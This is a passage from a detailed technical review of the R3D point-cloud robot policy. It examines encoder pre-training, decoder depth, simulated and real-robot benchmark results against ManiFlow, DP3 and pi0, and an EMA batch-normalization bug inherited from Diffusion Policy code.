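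Hong and colleagues did this pre-training themselves, on two collections of indoor scans (ScanNet and ARKitScenes) and PartNeXt, a set of synthetic objects with labelled parts. Because 1,024 points would cover a whole room too sparsely, they cut the scans into blocks before sampling.

Uni3D learns by image-text alignment. The training data pairs each 3D object with pictures and a caption, which an existing image-text model has already turned into lists of features. The encoder learns to give each point cloud features similar to those of its own picture and caption. If s_ij is the similarity between cloud i and picture j in a batch of N objects, a typical loss for cloud i is

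−log[exp(s_ii)/(exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_iN))].

Suppose a cloud has a similarity of 3 to its own picture and similarities of 1 and 0 to two other pictures. The fraction is then 0.84 and the loss is 0.17, compared with a loss of 1.10 if all three similarities were equal. This task trains the encoder to identify objects, but does less to make it encode where each part is.

TripoSG generates 3D shapes. Systems of this type usually compress a shape into a compact code and learn to rebuild its surface from it. Their encoders have to preserve the geometry of a complete object, even details that may not matter to a robot. But a robot's cameras capture several objects at once, and only the sides that face them.

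### Which pre-training helped

The revised version pairs each pre-trained encoder with the same design trained from scratch. None of these policies used augmentation or the hand-pose task. The scores are success rates in percent, and the averages are unweighted means:

| Encoder | Card, Easy | Second Easy task | Hammer, Hard | Lift pot, Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (PointSAM) | 75 | 83 | 24 | 56 | 59.5 |
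| PointSAM from scratch | 66 | 50 | 19 | 51 | 46.5 |
| Image-text alignment (Uni3D) | 72 | 93 | 17 | 69 | 62.8 |
| Uni3D from scratch | 59 | 51 | 10 | 51 | 42.8 |
| Shape generation (TripoSG) | 8 | 0 | 14 | 59 | 20.3 |
| TripoSG from scratch | 50 | 4 | 12 | 46 | 28.0 |

Pre-training on segmentation raised the average score by 13.0 points, and pre-training on alignment raised it by 20.0. With 100 attempts per score, the standard error of each gain is about 3 points, so both gains are convincing. The alignment gain was larger partly because Uni3D started from a lower average, and the two final averages are too close to tell which pre-training is better.

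The results therefore give no reason to prefer segmentation over alignment. Hong and colleagues chose segmentation for R3D because policies need to understand scenes, objects and parts, but they say both pre-training tasks transfer well. On the two Hard tasks, alignment added 12.5 points on average and segmentation added 5.0, about one standard error. Hong and colleagues also expect pre-training to make policies more robust to clutter and sensor noise, but the Hard scores only weakly support this for segmentation.

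Pre-training on shape generation lowered the average by 7.8 points, almost entirely because the score for moving the card fell from 50% to 8%. The score for lifting the pot rose by 13 points. Without any pre-training, the TripoSG encoder also scored only 4% on the second Easy task, while the other two designs reached about 50%. Part of the problem must therefore come from the encoder's design or from how the team connected it to the policy.

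The three pre-trained encoders differ in design and training data as well as in pre-training task. Measuring the effect of the task alone would require training the same encoder on the same data with each of the three tasks.

A separate test measured the effect of segmentation pre-training on five Easy tasks, using the policy's unpooled features. Pre-training raised the average from 72.2% to 81.8%, a gain of about four standard errors. Two thirds of the gain came from placing the shoe, and most of the rest from moving the card. Results for turning the switch and opening the microwave hardly changed. The April version's averages, which exclude the microwave task, are 65.75% without pre-training and 77.5% with it.

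The policies trained "from scratch" may still have used some pre-trained weights. R3D's transformer normally starts with weights from an image network, and neither version makes clear whether these policies kept them.

### Other tests of 3D pre-training

Liang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrap Dynamic-Aware 3D Visual Representation for Scalable Robot Learning*, also found that the pre-training task matters. They compared encoders on 14 simulated Meta-World tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. DP3, without pre-training, averaged 69.7%. Point-MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a point cloud, averaged 63.9%, and PointDif, which learns to reconstruct point clouds by diffusion, averaged 61.1%.

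Only their own method, AFRO, beat DP3, with 76.0%. AFRO compares the features of a scene at two moments and infers a short code for what changed between them. It then learns to predict the later features from the earlier ones and the code. This directs the encoder towards things that move and doesn't require a record of the robot's actions.

The weak results for Point-MAE and PointDif resemble the one for TripoSG, since all three involve reconstructing shapes. But Liang and colleagues kept the pre-trained encoders fixed while training the policies, whereas DP3's encoder could adapt to each task. Starting with the wrong features is a bigger handicap for an encoder that cannot change them. Yang and colleagues let FP3's encoders keep learning because earlier work had found that freezing can harm a policy.

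Liang and colleagues' real-robot results support this reading. They pre-trained encoders on RH20T, a large outside collection of robot recordings, then trained them further on four tasks. PointDif averaged 65%, compared with 53% after pre-training on the tasks' own data and 50% for DP3. AFRO rose from 70% to 84% with the same change. With 20 attempts per task, each of these gains is about two standard errors or less, but all four pre-trained methods improved by 10 to 14 points. Both the extra data and the encoder's further training could have contributed.

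*Sparse2Act* (2026) ties pre-training even more closely to control by training its encoder to predict robot actions from partly hidden point clouds. The final policy reuses only the encoder, so the robot data for pre-training can use a different set of actions from the final task.

### How deep should the decoder be?

ManiFlow uses a 12-layer decoder for every task. Hong and colleagues write in the revised version that they saw severe overfitting in their real-robot experiments: policies reached a low training loss but often failed when an object was in a very different position. They then varied the depth of R3D's decoder on the three Easy tasks. The April version has these results only for R3D's own encoder, and the revised version adds the light PointNet. These are the average success rates in percent:

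| Decoder blocks | R3D's encoder | Light PointNet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.0 | 47.7 |
| 6 | 73.7 | 50.7 |
| 8 | 79.3 | 49.0 |
| 10 | 75.3 | 51.7 |
| 12 | 73.3 | 52.0 |

R3D's encoder averaged 67.7% with 2 decoder blocks, which were probably too few. Beyond that, the pattern is weak. The drop from 8 blocks to 12 is 6.0 points, with a standard error of a little over 3 for 100 attempts per score. Averaging over five checkpoints would reduce that error, but not the differences between training runs. The decoder also did worse with 6 blocks than with either 4 or 8, for no obvious reason. Hong and colleagues put the best depth between 4 and 8 blocks, yet 6 blocks did no better than 12.

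The revised version states that 12 blocks is past the optimum for both encoders, but the light encoder got its highest average in the table with 12 blocks. That lead means little, since the five averages differ by at most 4.3 points, about one standard error. A two-block decoder did about as well, placing the shoe in 48% of attempts and turning the switch in 44%, compared with 46% and 49% for 12 blocks.

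So these tests don't show that ManiFlow's decoder is too deep for its encoder. They also give little support to another of Hong and colleagues' conclusions, that a stronger encoder needs a deeper decoder. That conclusion rests on comparing R3D's peak at 8 blocks with the light encoder's peaks at 2 or 6, but the scores change too little with depth for those peaks to be meaningful.

R3D uses four decoder blocks, mainly because a shallower decoder runs faster. It scores 3.3 points lower than it does with eight blocks, a difference of about one standard error. All the depth tests used 50 demonstrations per task, so they don't show whether a deeper decoder would do better with more data.

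## How well does R3D perform in simulation and on a real robot?

R3D has the highest average on all three simulated benchmarks and on the real robot. It clearly beats DP3 everywhere and ManiFlow on RoboTwin's Easy tasks, but its 3-point lead over ManiFlow on the Hard tasks could be chance. On a real arm, it succeeded in 61% of attempts at six tasks, compared with 44% for the image-based Diffusion Policy. By late 2026, image-based models trained on much more data were averaging over 90% across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, but R3D has no published score on that test.

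### RoboTwin 2.0

Hong and colleagues chose five of RoboTwin's 50 tasks for each setting, and only the hammer task appears in both. These are the success rates on the Easy tasks, in percent:

| Policy | Hammer | Card | Switch | Microwave | Shoe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 91 | 85 | 56 | 100 | 87 | 83.8 |
| ManiFlow | 94 | 74 | 43 | 98 | 56 | 73.0 |
| iDP3 | 92 | 69 | 52 | 57 | 43 | 62.6 |
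| DP3 | 72 | 68 | 46 | 61 | 58 | 61.0 |
| Spatial Forcing | 47 | 60 | 37 | 85 | 22 | 50.2 |
| RDT | 77 | 43 | 35 | 37 | 35 | 45.4 |
| Diffusion Policy | 42 | 47 | 36 | 5 | 23 | 30.6 |

The first four policies use point clouds and the other three use images. RDT is a large pre-trained policy for two-armed robots, and Spatial Forcing adds training in 3D structure to another pre-trained policy, π0.

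If each score comes from 100 attempts, R3D's 10.8-point lead over ManiFlow has a standard error of 2.3 points, so luck in the test attempts can't explain it. More than half of the lead comes from the shoe-placing task. On the other four tasks, R3D leads by an average of 5.8 points, a little over two standard errors.

The Hard results are much closer. The rows marked "official" show the scores from Chen and colleagues for comparison:

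| Policy | Hammer | Lift pot | Adjust bottle | Burger and fries | Press stapler | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 37 | 67 | 98 | 95 | 27 | 64.8 |
| ManiFlow | 31 | 65 | 96 | 72 | 44 | 61.6 |
| iDP3 | 5 | 9 | 82 | 34 | 8 | 27.6 |
| DP3 | 8 | 10 | 62 | 18 | 15 | 22.6 |
| DP3, official | 8 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 6.4 |
| RDT | 9 | 12 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 22.2 |
| RDT, official | 37 | 9 | 75 | 27 | 24 | 34.4 |

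R3D leads ManiFlow by 3.2 points, with a standard error of 2.6. R3D is 23 points ahead on the burger task, and without that task ManiFlow would lead by 59.0% to 57.3%. R3D trails by 17 points at pressing the stapler. That gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably a real difference, but the study doesn't explain it.

Neither version explains how the team chose the tasks. In the official results, the five Easy tasks are easier than average for all three policies that can be compared. RDT averages 45.4% on these five and 34.5% on all 50, DP3 averages 61.0% and 55.2%, and Diffusion Policy averages 30.6% and 28.0%. R3D's average therefore doesn't show how it would do on tasks where DP3 almost always fails, such as stacking three blocks (1%) or arranging blocks by size (2%).

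### Are the comparisons fair?

All 15 Easy scores for DP3, RDT and Diffusion Policy match those Chen and colleagues had published, so Hong and colleagues almost certainly reused them, which is reasonable with an official benchmark. This probably explains why DP3 placed the shoe in 58% of attempts here, but a similar DP3 policy did so in only 41% in the normalization test. The 41% came from the R3D team's own training, while the 58% appears to come from the benchmark's developers.

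On the three tasks that appear in both tests, the official DP3 averages 66%, about 8 points higher than the R3D team's own version with Layer Normalization, so reusing the official scores didn't make DP3 look worse.

The Hard rows are more difficult to explain. DP3's average is 16 points above the official result, while RDT's is 12 points below. The RoboTwin 2.0 policies in *ManiFlow* trained on 50 demonstrations per task in randomized scenes. Such training could explain DP3's higher scores, but it should have helped RDT too. Two of DP3's five Hard scores, 8% and 18%, match the official ones exactly, so the row may combine official scores with new ones from a different set-up.

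ManiFlow is the most informative baseline because it comes closest to R3D, and its scores appear to come from the R3D team's own training runs. But the comparison is between complete systems. R3D had a pre-trained encoder, stronger augmentation and 1,024 points, while ManiFlow's encoder processed 128. R3D's scores also seem to be averaged over five checkpoints, and it isn't clear whether ManiFlow's are too.

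### ManiSkill2 and Meta-World

*ManiSkill2* is a simulator for single-armed robots. Hong and colleagues used three of its tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations each, and split the hardest one, inserting a peg into a hole, into three stages. These are the success rates in percent:

| Policy | Pick up cube | Stack cube | Grasp peg | Align peg | Insert peg | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
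| R3D | 97 | 24 | 97 | 75 | 21 | 55.2 |
| ACT with PonderV2 | 87 | 35 | 65 | 23 | 2 | 42.4 |
| Diffusion Policy with PointNet | 70 | 0 | 83 | 16 | 1 | 34.0 |
| Diffusion Policy with SpUNet34 | 71 | 4 | 82 | 9 | 1 | 33.4 |
| DP3 | 57 | 14 | 41 | 3 | 0 | 23.0 |

PonderV2 is a pre-trained version of the SpUNet34 encoder. R3D's reported average is 55.2%, but its five task scores average 62.8%, so either the reported average or at least one task score is wrong. The averages for the other four policies are correct. The same mismatch appears in both versions of the study and on the project page. R3D has the highest average with either figure.

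The average also gives the peg task three fifths of the weight. If only the final stage of each task is counted, R3D completes 97%, 24% and 21% of attempts at the three tasks, an average of 47.3%, compared with 41.3% for ACT with PonderV2. With 100 attempts per score, that 6-point lead is only about two standard errors. R3D's advantage at aligning the peg, 75% to 23%, is far too large to be due to chance, so it seems better at precise positioning, though it still fails to insert the peg in about four out of five attempts.

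The two Diffusion Policy scores for picking up the cube match those Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024, so these baselines may not be new runs either. DP3 ran without colour on this benchmark, while R3D used colour.

The third benchmark, *Meta-World*, appears only in the revised version. Hong and colleagues trained one policy on a group of hard tasks, with a written instruction specifying the task. R3D averaged 60.7%, ManiFlow 51.7%, 3D FlowMatch Actor (another recent 3D policy) 43.3% and DP3 37.5%.

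The paper doesn't report scores for individual tasks or the number of attempts. With 600 attempts per policy, R3D's 9-point lead over ManiFlow would be about three standard errors, but with 120 it would be less than one and a half. The paper also doesn't describe any language input to R3D's network, so it isn't clear how the policy receives the instruction.

### Six tasks on a real arm

The team ran the real-world tests on an xArm6, a single robot arm, with two depth cameras. Each task had 50 demonstrations, and each policy got 50 attempts. An attempt failed if the robot got stuck or took longer than 60 seconds.

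The success criteria were fairly strict. The robot had to stand the cup upright in a hole in a foam board and put the banana completely inside the plate. It had to lift the kettle by its handle and centre it on a marked spot on the stove. It also had to open the drawer at least halfway and fold the towel so that its sides lined up. The starting positions varied. The kettle, for example, could start anywhere in a 20-centimetre square, turned by up to 60 degrees either way.

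| Policy | Stack three blocks | Place cup | Banana on plate | Kettle on stove | Open drawer | Fold towel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 12 | 82 | 64 | 76 | 64 | 66 | 60.7 |
| Diffusion Policy | 12 | 58 | 48 | 64 | 46 | 36 | 44.0 |
| DP3 | 2 | 12 | 42 | 40 | 28 | 54 | 29.7 |

R3D's 16.7-point lead over Diffusion Policy is secure, with a standard error of 3.7, and its lead over DP3 is even more secure. The results for single tasks are less certain. R3D leads Diffusion Policy by more than two standard errors only on the cup and towel tasks, and the 12-point difference on the kettle task could easily be due to chance.

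All three policies did poorly at stacking blocks. In 50 attempts each, R3D and Diffusion Policy both succeeded 6 times, and DP3 succeeded once. Longer tasks give a policy more chances to fail. For example, a policy that completes each of three moves half the time will finish all three only about 12% of the time.

Diffusion Policy beat DP3 by 14 points on the real robot, although DP3 scored twice as high on the Easy tasks in simulation. Noisy depth measurements are a likely reason. *R3DP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated study with a similar name, tested DP3 on ten simulated tasks. DP3 averaged 57.6% with the simulator's exact depth but 28.2% with depth estimated from ordinary images. Depth cameras are usually more accurate than such estimates, so the drop on a real robot may be smaller.

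The R3D team also cleaned the depth images for training but not for testing. If DP3 was trained on the same point clouds, the test data contained noise that it had never seen. R3D also went from clean training images to noisy test images, but its data augmentation had prepared it for noise and missing points.

DP3 sometimes outperforms Diffusion Policy on real robots. In four tasks with 30 attempts each, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 48.4% for DP3 and 30.8% for Diffusion Policy, a difference of nearly three standard errors. DP3's poor results in the R3D study may therefore depend partly on the tasks and on how the R3D team set it up.

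### Comparison with π0

On three of the six tasks (the kettle, the drawer and the towel), the team also tested ManiFlow and π0. π0 is a large image-based policy that follows written instructions and has already trained on a huge collection of robot data. The table shows average success rates in percent, including tests with one camera and with coloured flashing lights:

| Condition | R3D | π0 | Diffusion Policy | ManiFlow | DP3 |
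|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras, normal light | 68.7 | 52.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 40.7 |
| One camera, normal light | 51.3 | not tested | 30.7 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| Two cameras, flashing light | 58.7 | 44.0 | 36.7 | 40.7 | 30.7 |

With two cameras and normal light, R3D leads π0 by 16.7 points, about three standard errors. Most of that lead comes from the kettle task, where R3D succeeded in 76% of attempts and π0 in 46%. On the towel task, they scored 66% and 62%, which isn't a clear difference. On the drawer and towel tasks together, R3D leads by 10 points, about one and a half standard errors.

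A small policy trained on 50 demonstrations can beat a large pre-trained one on a particular task. But the study gives few details about how the team adapted π0, the large policy, to the real robot, and such models can be sensitive to that step.

It's also unclear which R3D encoder produced these scores, since the April version names the tiny encoder and the revised version names the small one. Either one of these is wrong, or the revised version describes new tests but gives the old scores.

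The revised version is also inconsistent about what input the other policies received. According to its main text, all methods ran on "identical real-time fused input", but according to its appendix, each method kept its "native input representation". The appendix is more plausible because π0 and the standard Diffusion Policy take images, which they also received in the speed test. If the appendix is right, the tests compare whole systems using the same cameras rather than different networks given the same data.

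### Adding a camera

The second camera, mounted on the arm, raised R3D's average from 51.3% to 68.7%, a gain of about three standard errors. Most of the gain again came from the kettle task, which rose from 40% to 76%. The drawer task improved by 12 points and the towel task by only 4. With a single camera, the policies made larger positioning errors and often froze partway through a task.

Much of the gain may come from a close-up view of the gripper, which helps an image-based policy too. The image-based Diffusion Policy gained as much as R3D, 18.0 points, while DP3 gained 14.7 and ManiFlow 9.3. Hong and colleagues present the gain as an advantage of point clouds, which can merge several views into one scene.

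The position of the extra camera may matter a lot. In simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues, Diffusion Policy dropped from 36.1% to 17.6% with a second camera, which faced the robot from the front and didn't move with the arm.

R3D with one camera did about as well as π0 and Diffusion Policy did with two, so it could be useful where a second camera is impractical. This comparison also covers only three tasks.

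### Flashing lights

R3D uses colour, so a change in lighting could hurt its performance. To test this, the team lit the scene with a disco light that kept changing colour. R3D's average fell by 10 points to 58.7%, which was still 14.7 points above π0's, a gap of more than two standard errors.

The revised version reports that R3D had the "smallest drop" of all the methods when the lighting changed, but the paper's scores contradict this. ManiFlow lost 6.7 points, π0 8.0, DP3 10.0 and Diffusion Policy 12.0. Each drop has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test can't rank the policies by how well they handle changes in lighting. R3D still worked under the changed lighting and kept its lead.

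On the project page for *R3D*, the team attributes this robustness to colour jitter. That is plausible, but they didn't test R3D without jitter on the real robot. The page also leaves π0 out of its lighting comparison.

### How fast does R3D make decisions?

R3D takes 65 milliseconds to produce a sequence of actions on an RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. On the same card, DP3 takes 115 milliseconds, ManiFlow 122, π0 138 and Diffusion Policy 140. Hong and colleagues averaged each policy's time over 100 runs after a warm-up period.

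The decoder takes most of the time because it runs once for every denoising step. R3D's four-block decoder takes 36 milliseconds in total, compared with 99 for DP3's convolutional one. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 30 milliseconds for the rest of R3D and 17 for the rest of DP3. R3D's larger encoder therefore adds about 13 milliseconds, but its decoder saves 63.

The short decoder is a convincing explanation for the saving, but the measurements don't separate its effect from that of the number of steps. Each policy ran with its usual number, and the study doesn't report R3D's. If R3D takes fewer steps than DP3, part of the saving comes from the difference in steps.

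The timings also exclude the time needed to turn camera images into a point cloud, which can be substantial. Zhang and colleagues measured 57 milliseconds for DP3 to build and encode its point cloud on a newer graphics card. Image-based policies don't need a point cloud, so R3D's speed advantage over them in practice could be smaller than the 73 to 75 milliseconds in the test. Its advantage over DP3 should be less affected, since both start from point clouds.

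### RoboTwin results in late 2026

The highest scores on RoboTwin 2.0 now come from image-based models, many of them world-action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change as well as what the robot should do. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) lists results for several of them in October, and *Rolling-WAM* (2026), *The Right Future for Action* (2026) and *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) introduce others. These are average success rates over all 50 tasks, in percent, with the official DP3 result for comparison:

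| Model | Clean scenes | Randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Model from *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* | 94.6 | 93.0 |
| Rolling-WAM | 93.5 | 93.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| ImageWAM | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| ARPS, from *The Right Future for Action* | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| π0.5, the successor to π0 | 82.7 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 65.9 | 58.4 |
| DP3, official | 55.2 | 5.0 |

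R3D isn't in this ranking because the team tested it on only nine tasks. The October list in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* doesn't include any point-cloud policies either.

The training data differs too. *PerturBot* (2026) distinguishes a "Full" set-up, with clean and randomized demonstrations, from one with only clean demonstrations. The top models generally use the "Full" set-up, which can add 500 randomized demonstrations per task to the 50 clean ones, while R3D had 50 in total.

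π0's results suggest how much this matters. When Chen and colleagues trained it on 50 clean demonstrations per task, it averaged 46.4% in clean scenes and 16.3% in randomized ones. The newer figures are 20 points higher in clean scenes and 42 points higher in randomized ones. R3D also did better with more demonstrations.

In randomized scenes, the newer models score far higher than R3D on individual tasks. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 98% on the hammer task and 99% on lifting the pot, compared with 37% and 67% for R3D. On pressing the stapler, R3D's worst task, the six models compared in *Rolling-WAM* scored between 50% and 98%, while R3D scored 27%.

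In clean scenes, R3D opened the microwave in every attempt, while ZimaBlue succeeded in 79%. In *SAVE-WAM* (2026), LingBot-VA scored between 56% and 94% on that task across five configurations. Turning the switch, R3D's weakest Easy task, is also among the three hardest for ARPS.

These comparisons show how well robots can now do on the benchmark, but not whether images or point clouds work better. Finding that out would require training both kinds of policy on the same demonstrations and testing them on all 50 tasks.

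## Which other systems have the bug, and who has confirmed the findings?

The EMA bug harms policies that contain Batch Normalization (BN) and run on an EMA copy with outdated running statistics. The faulty code spread from Diffusion Policy to other projects, including LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, but most policies known to be derived from it don't contain BN. Anyone can confirm the fault by reading the code, and programmers outside robotics had discussed the same omission by 2021. The evidence that the fix restores performance comes from Hong and colleagues' own tests, which didn't include the three encoders behind DP3's original result.

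### How the code spread

Robotics researchers often start by copying another team's code and changing it. LeRobot's early installation instructions told users to download the whole Diffusion Policy repository and copy it into a Python folder, which LeRobot's programmers called a "hack". In March 2024, they put the files they needed directly into LeRobot, as D-Robotics' copy of *Merge pull request #16* shows. After that, a correction to the original code would reach LeRobot only if someone noticed it and made the same change there.

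At least two projects reused the faulty EMA update code, which copies batch normalization's trained scale and shift but not its running mean and variance. One version, hosted by D-Robotics, comes from the code for RDT, the large two-armed policy in the RoboTwin comparison. The other was part of LeRobot until its programmers deleted it in *Remove EMA model from Diffusion Policy (#134)*, also hosted by D-Robotics.

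LeRobot's programmers evidently read this part closely. In the RDT version, the comment "skip batchnorms" appears beside a line that copies BN's parameters. LeRobot's comment correctly describes the code as copying BN parameters and "non-trainable parameters" directly. That wording still seems to include the running statistics, which the loop never reaches.

The RDT version also contains a disabled check that the loop covers every parameter. The loop does, so turning on the check wouldn't have exposed the bug.

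Other projects also build on DP3, some of them indirectly. The code page for *ManiFlow* includes thanks to the developers of Diffusion Policy, DP3, iDP3, RDT and RoboTwin for their code. RoboTwin has its own scripts for training DP3. A user called albilo released *DP3 floating-gripper garment policies*, a set of clothes-handling policies that depend on another project's version of DP3.

These links show where to look for the bug, but they don't prove that every project kept the faulty file. In the revised R3D study, Hong and colleagues first write that DP3 and other methods built on the code "may inherit" the problem, but later write that every BN encoder tested in the DP3 paper did inherit it. The second statement is probably right, given DP3's origins and the collapse that Hong's team reproduced with the faulty code.

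### Which policies are exposed

A policy is exposed only if three things are true. It contains BN layers that keep updating their running statistics during training, the program leaves those statistics out when it updates the EMA copy, and the copy controls the robot. This is how the main systems compare:

| Policy | Exposed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original image-based Diffusion Policy | No | Uses Group Normalization |
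| DP3 with its own encoder | No | Uses Layer Normalization (LN) |
| DP3 with a BN encoder | Yes, with the faulty code | Meets all three conditions |
| ManiFlow with point clouds | No | Keeps DP3's type of encoder |
| R3D | No | Uses LN |
| RDT | Probably not | Built from transformers, which rarely use BN |
| Early LeRobot version of Diffusion Policy | Not by default | Uses Group Normalization |
| LeRobot version after the deletion | No | Has no EMA copy |

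Most of these policies avoid the bug only because of the encoder they use, which helps explain how the bug could remain in popular code.

LeRobot inherited both Group Normalization and the EMA copy, and its early settings, in D-Robotics' copy of *backup wip*, turned them on by default. A user who switched Group Normalization off would have hit the bug. The effect might have been mild with a pre-trained encoder. LeRobot built the whole network before duplicating it, so the copy could have started with the statistics from pre-training.

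Deleting the EMA copy removed the fault from LeRobot, but its programmers didn't delete it because of BN. In the settings for PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, they wrote that averaging the weights "does not improve the results". The default policy had no BN, so the bug is unlikely to have influenced that finding. By contrast, Block and colleagues found that averaging made imitation policies more reliable, but LeRobot's finding comes from only one task.

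iDP3, with its new convolutional encoder, is harder to classify. It grasped the cup in about half of its attempts, so it clearly hadn't collapsed. That makes a badly outdated set of running statistics unlikely, though it can't rule out a milder effect. ManiFlow also has an image-based version whose settings refer to timm, a library of image networks. Some of those networks use BN and others don't, so the risk depends on the encoder a user chooses.

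albilo's garment policies run on an EMA copy and evidently work. A rule that simply holds the current position has an error of 48.9 millimetres, and one that continues at the same speed has an error of 28.3. The policies do 4.5 to 8 times better, which implies an error of about 6 millimetres. When some variants did worse than expected, albilo considered the encoder's capacity as a cause and ruled it out.

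### Checking and repairing a saved policy

One can check for the bug without running a robot by comparing the batch counters in the BN layers of the trained network and its EMA copy. The faulty code updates neither the counters nor the running statistics in the copy, so if the copy's counters haven't increased during training, its statistics are out of date. After 10,000 training batches, the trained network's counter would normally read 10,000, while the copy's would still read 0. With a pre-trained encoder, both counters might start above zero, but only the trained network's would increase.

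If a saved file contains both the trained network and its averaged copy, its owner can also repair the policy without retraining, because the bug changes neither what the trained network learns nor the averaged weights. The owner would only need to copy the running mean and variance from the trained network to the averaged one, then test the policy again.

If Ze and colleagues still have the networks from their 2024 experiments, they could use this method to check the old result. It would be a better test than training new policies because it would change only the running statistics and keep the same weights, demonstrations and random starting points.

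### Earlier reports of the problem

Programmers had run into this problem in other kinds of networks. In *EMA with batch norm seems to be not working...?*, a post on PyTorch's discussion forum, someone describes averaging a network's parameters but not its buffers. Other networks improved with averaging, but a ResNet-18 with batch norm "doesn't learn". The post has no controlled test, but the pattern is the same as in the R3D study.

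The GitHub issue reposted by Lightrun also proposes a fix, which is to average the buffers in the same way as the parameters. In December 2021, the programmer lucidrains replied that batch normalization's statistics are already a moving average, and wanted to read a paper on the subject before deciding whether to average them again or just copy them. Hong and colleagues later copied them.

The difference is in how old the information is. In a moving average that keeps a fraction λ of its old value at each step, the average age of the information is

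λ/(1 − λ)

steps. BN's running statistics keep 0.9 of their old value, so their average age is 9 batches. If the EMA copy keeps 0.99 of its old weights, their average age is 99 updates. Copying the statistics therefore combines weights from about 99 updates ago with statistics from about 9 batches ago. Averaging the statistics again would make their average age 9 + 99 = 108, much closer to that of the weights.

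So a second average has some advantage while the network is changing quickly. But it isn't exact either, because the average of several networks' statistics generally differs from the statistics of a network with averaged weights. Late in training, the choice should hardly matter.

The code already copies BN's scale and shift, so after Hong and colleagues' repair, everything in a BN layer comes from the current trained network.

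The averaging tool in MMagic's *average model* averages only parameters by default, but users can set an option to average buffers too. Programmers who see this option at least learn that they need to decide how to handle buffers, which they wouldn't learn from Diffusion Policy's code.

### A related fault in DPPO

DPPO, a method that trains a diffusion policy on demonstrations and then improves it by reinforcement learning, had a different EMA bug. According to its *Pre-training experiments* notes, the code updated the EMA copy too rarely, which slowed the first stage of training. The developers announced a fix on 20 November 2024.

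As an illustration, suppose each update to the copy used for testing keeps 99% of the copy's old weights. The copy lags about 100 training steps behind the network if the program updates it after every step, and about 5,000 if the program updates it only every 50 steps. The network can therefore learn quickly while the copy seems to learn slowly.

The developers wrote that training needed far fewer passes through the data after the correction, for example 3,000 on one group of simulated tasks with exact state information and 1,000 with images. Longer training had hidden the fault in DPPO because a slow copy eventually catches up. But longer training can't correct running statistics that never change, which may be why the BN policies failed so completely.

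In both cases, researchers could mistake a fault in the copy for a property of the learning method. DPPO's developers kept the old code available as version 0.6 for reproducing the paper's experiments, and put the new settings in version 0.7. The revised R3D study is less clear about its own history, because it presents the advice to avoid BN as DP3's conclusion and doesn't mention that the April version gave the same advice.

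### What Hong and colleagues did not rerun

Hong and colleagues didn't test PointNet++, PointNeXt or Point Transformer, the three encoders behind DP3's original result, after repairing the code, so it's unclear how much of the 2024 failure came from the bug. Uni3D and PointSAM are transformers with pre-trained weights, while the older encoders process groups of points in other ways. Point Transformer might still do badly with ten demonstrations even after the repair.

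Repeating the original comparison for the three encoders would take 54 training runs, with three runs per encoder on each of six tasks. DP3's own encoder averaged 78.3% on those tasks. If the repaired encoders came close to that, the bug would account for nearly all of the original gap, but if they reached only 40%, the bug would have exaggerated a real disadvantage.

Rerunning PointNet with a T-Net but no BN layers anywhere could also settle why that policy averaged only 26.8%. A higher score would mean that BN layers left inside the T-Net were at least partly responsible, while an unchanged score would mean the T-Net itself hurt the policy. On both points, the revised version's statement that the scaling paradox "is resolved" goes beyond what the tests show.

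### Outside support for the findings

The strongest outside evidence is that the omission is visible in the RDT and LeRobot copies of the code, which other teams maintained. Reports from outside robotics make it more believable that such a small omission can stop a network from working. Neither kind of evidence shows whether BN and LN perform equally well after the repair. The only evidence for that is the R3D study's own scores on three simulated tasks.

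The *ManiFlow* code page also recommends dense conditioning and colour jitter. This advice from another team supports R3D's findings but doesn't replicate its experiments.

The same page recommends 128 to 256 points for cropped scenes with well-calibrated cameras, but 2,048 to 4,096 for cluttered ones. Hong and colleagues list 128 points for ManiFlow on RoboTwin and give no separate number for the cluttered Hard setting. If they also used 128 there, ManiFlow may have had too few points to perform at its best in R3D's comparison.

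That matters because R3D's lead on the Hard tasks is small. The official point clouds contain only 1,024 points, so giving ManiFlow the recommended number would have required changing the protocol, but it could have received more than 128. On the Easy tasks, where R3D's lead is much larger, 128 points is within the recommended range.

Hong and colleagues have made their work easier to repeat by publishing network weights and commands for training on RoboTwin and ManiSkill. The published network has 13.9 million parameters. At four bytes each, they take up 53 megabytes (counting a megabyte as 1,024 × 1,024 bytes), the size the study gives for its tiny encoder. The file therefore probably contains only the pre-trained encoder, not a complete policy. If so, anyone who wants to check R3D's success rates would have to train the rest of the network first.

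The May copy of that page and the April copy of the project page contain only the withdrawn explanation of the failure. Someone who starts from either one might replace the BN layers in a pre-trained encoder when they only needed to correct the code that updates the EMA copy.
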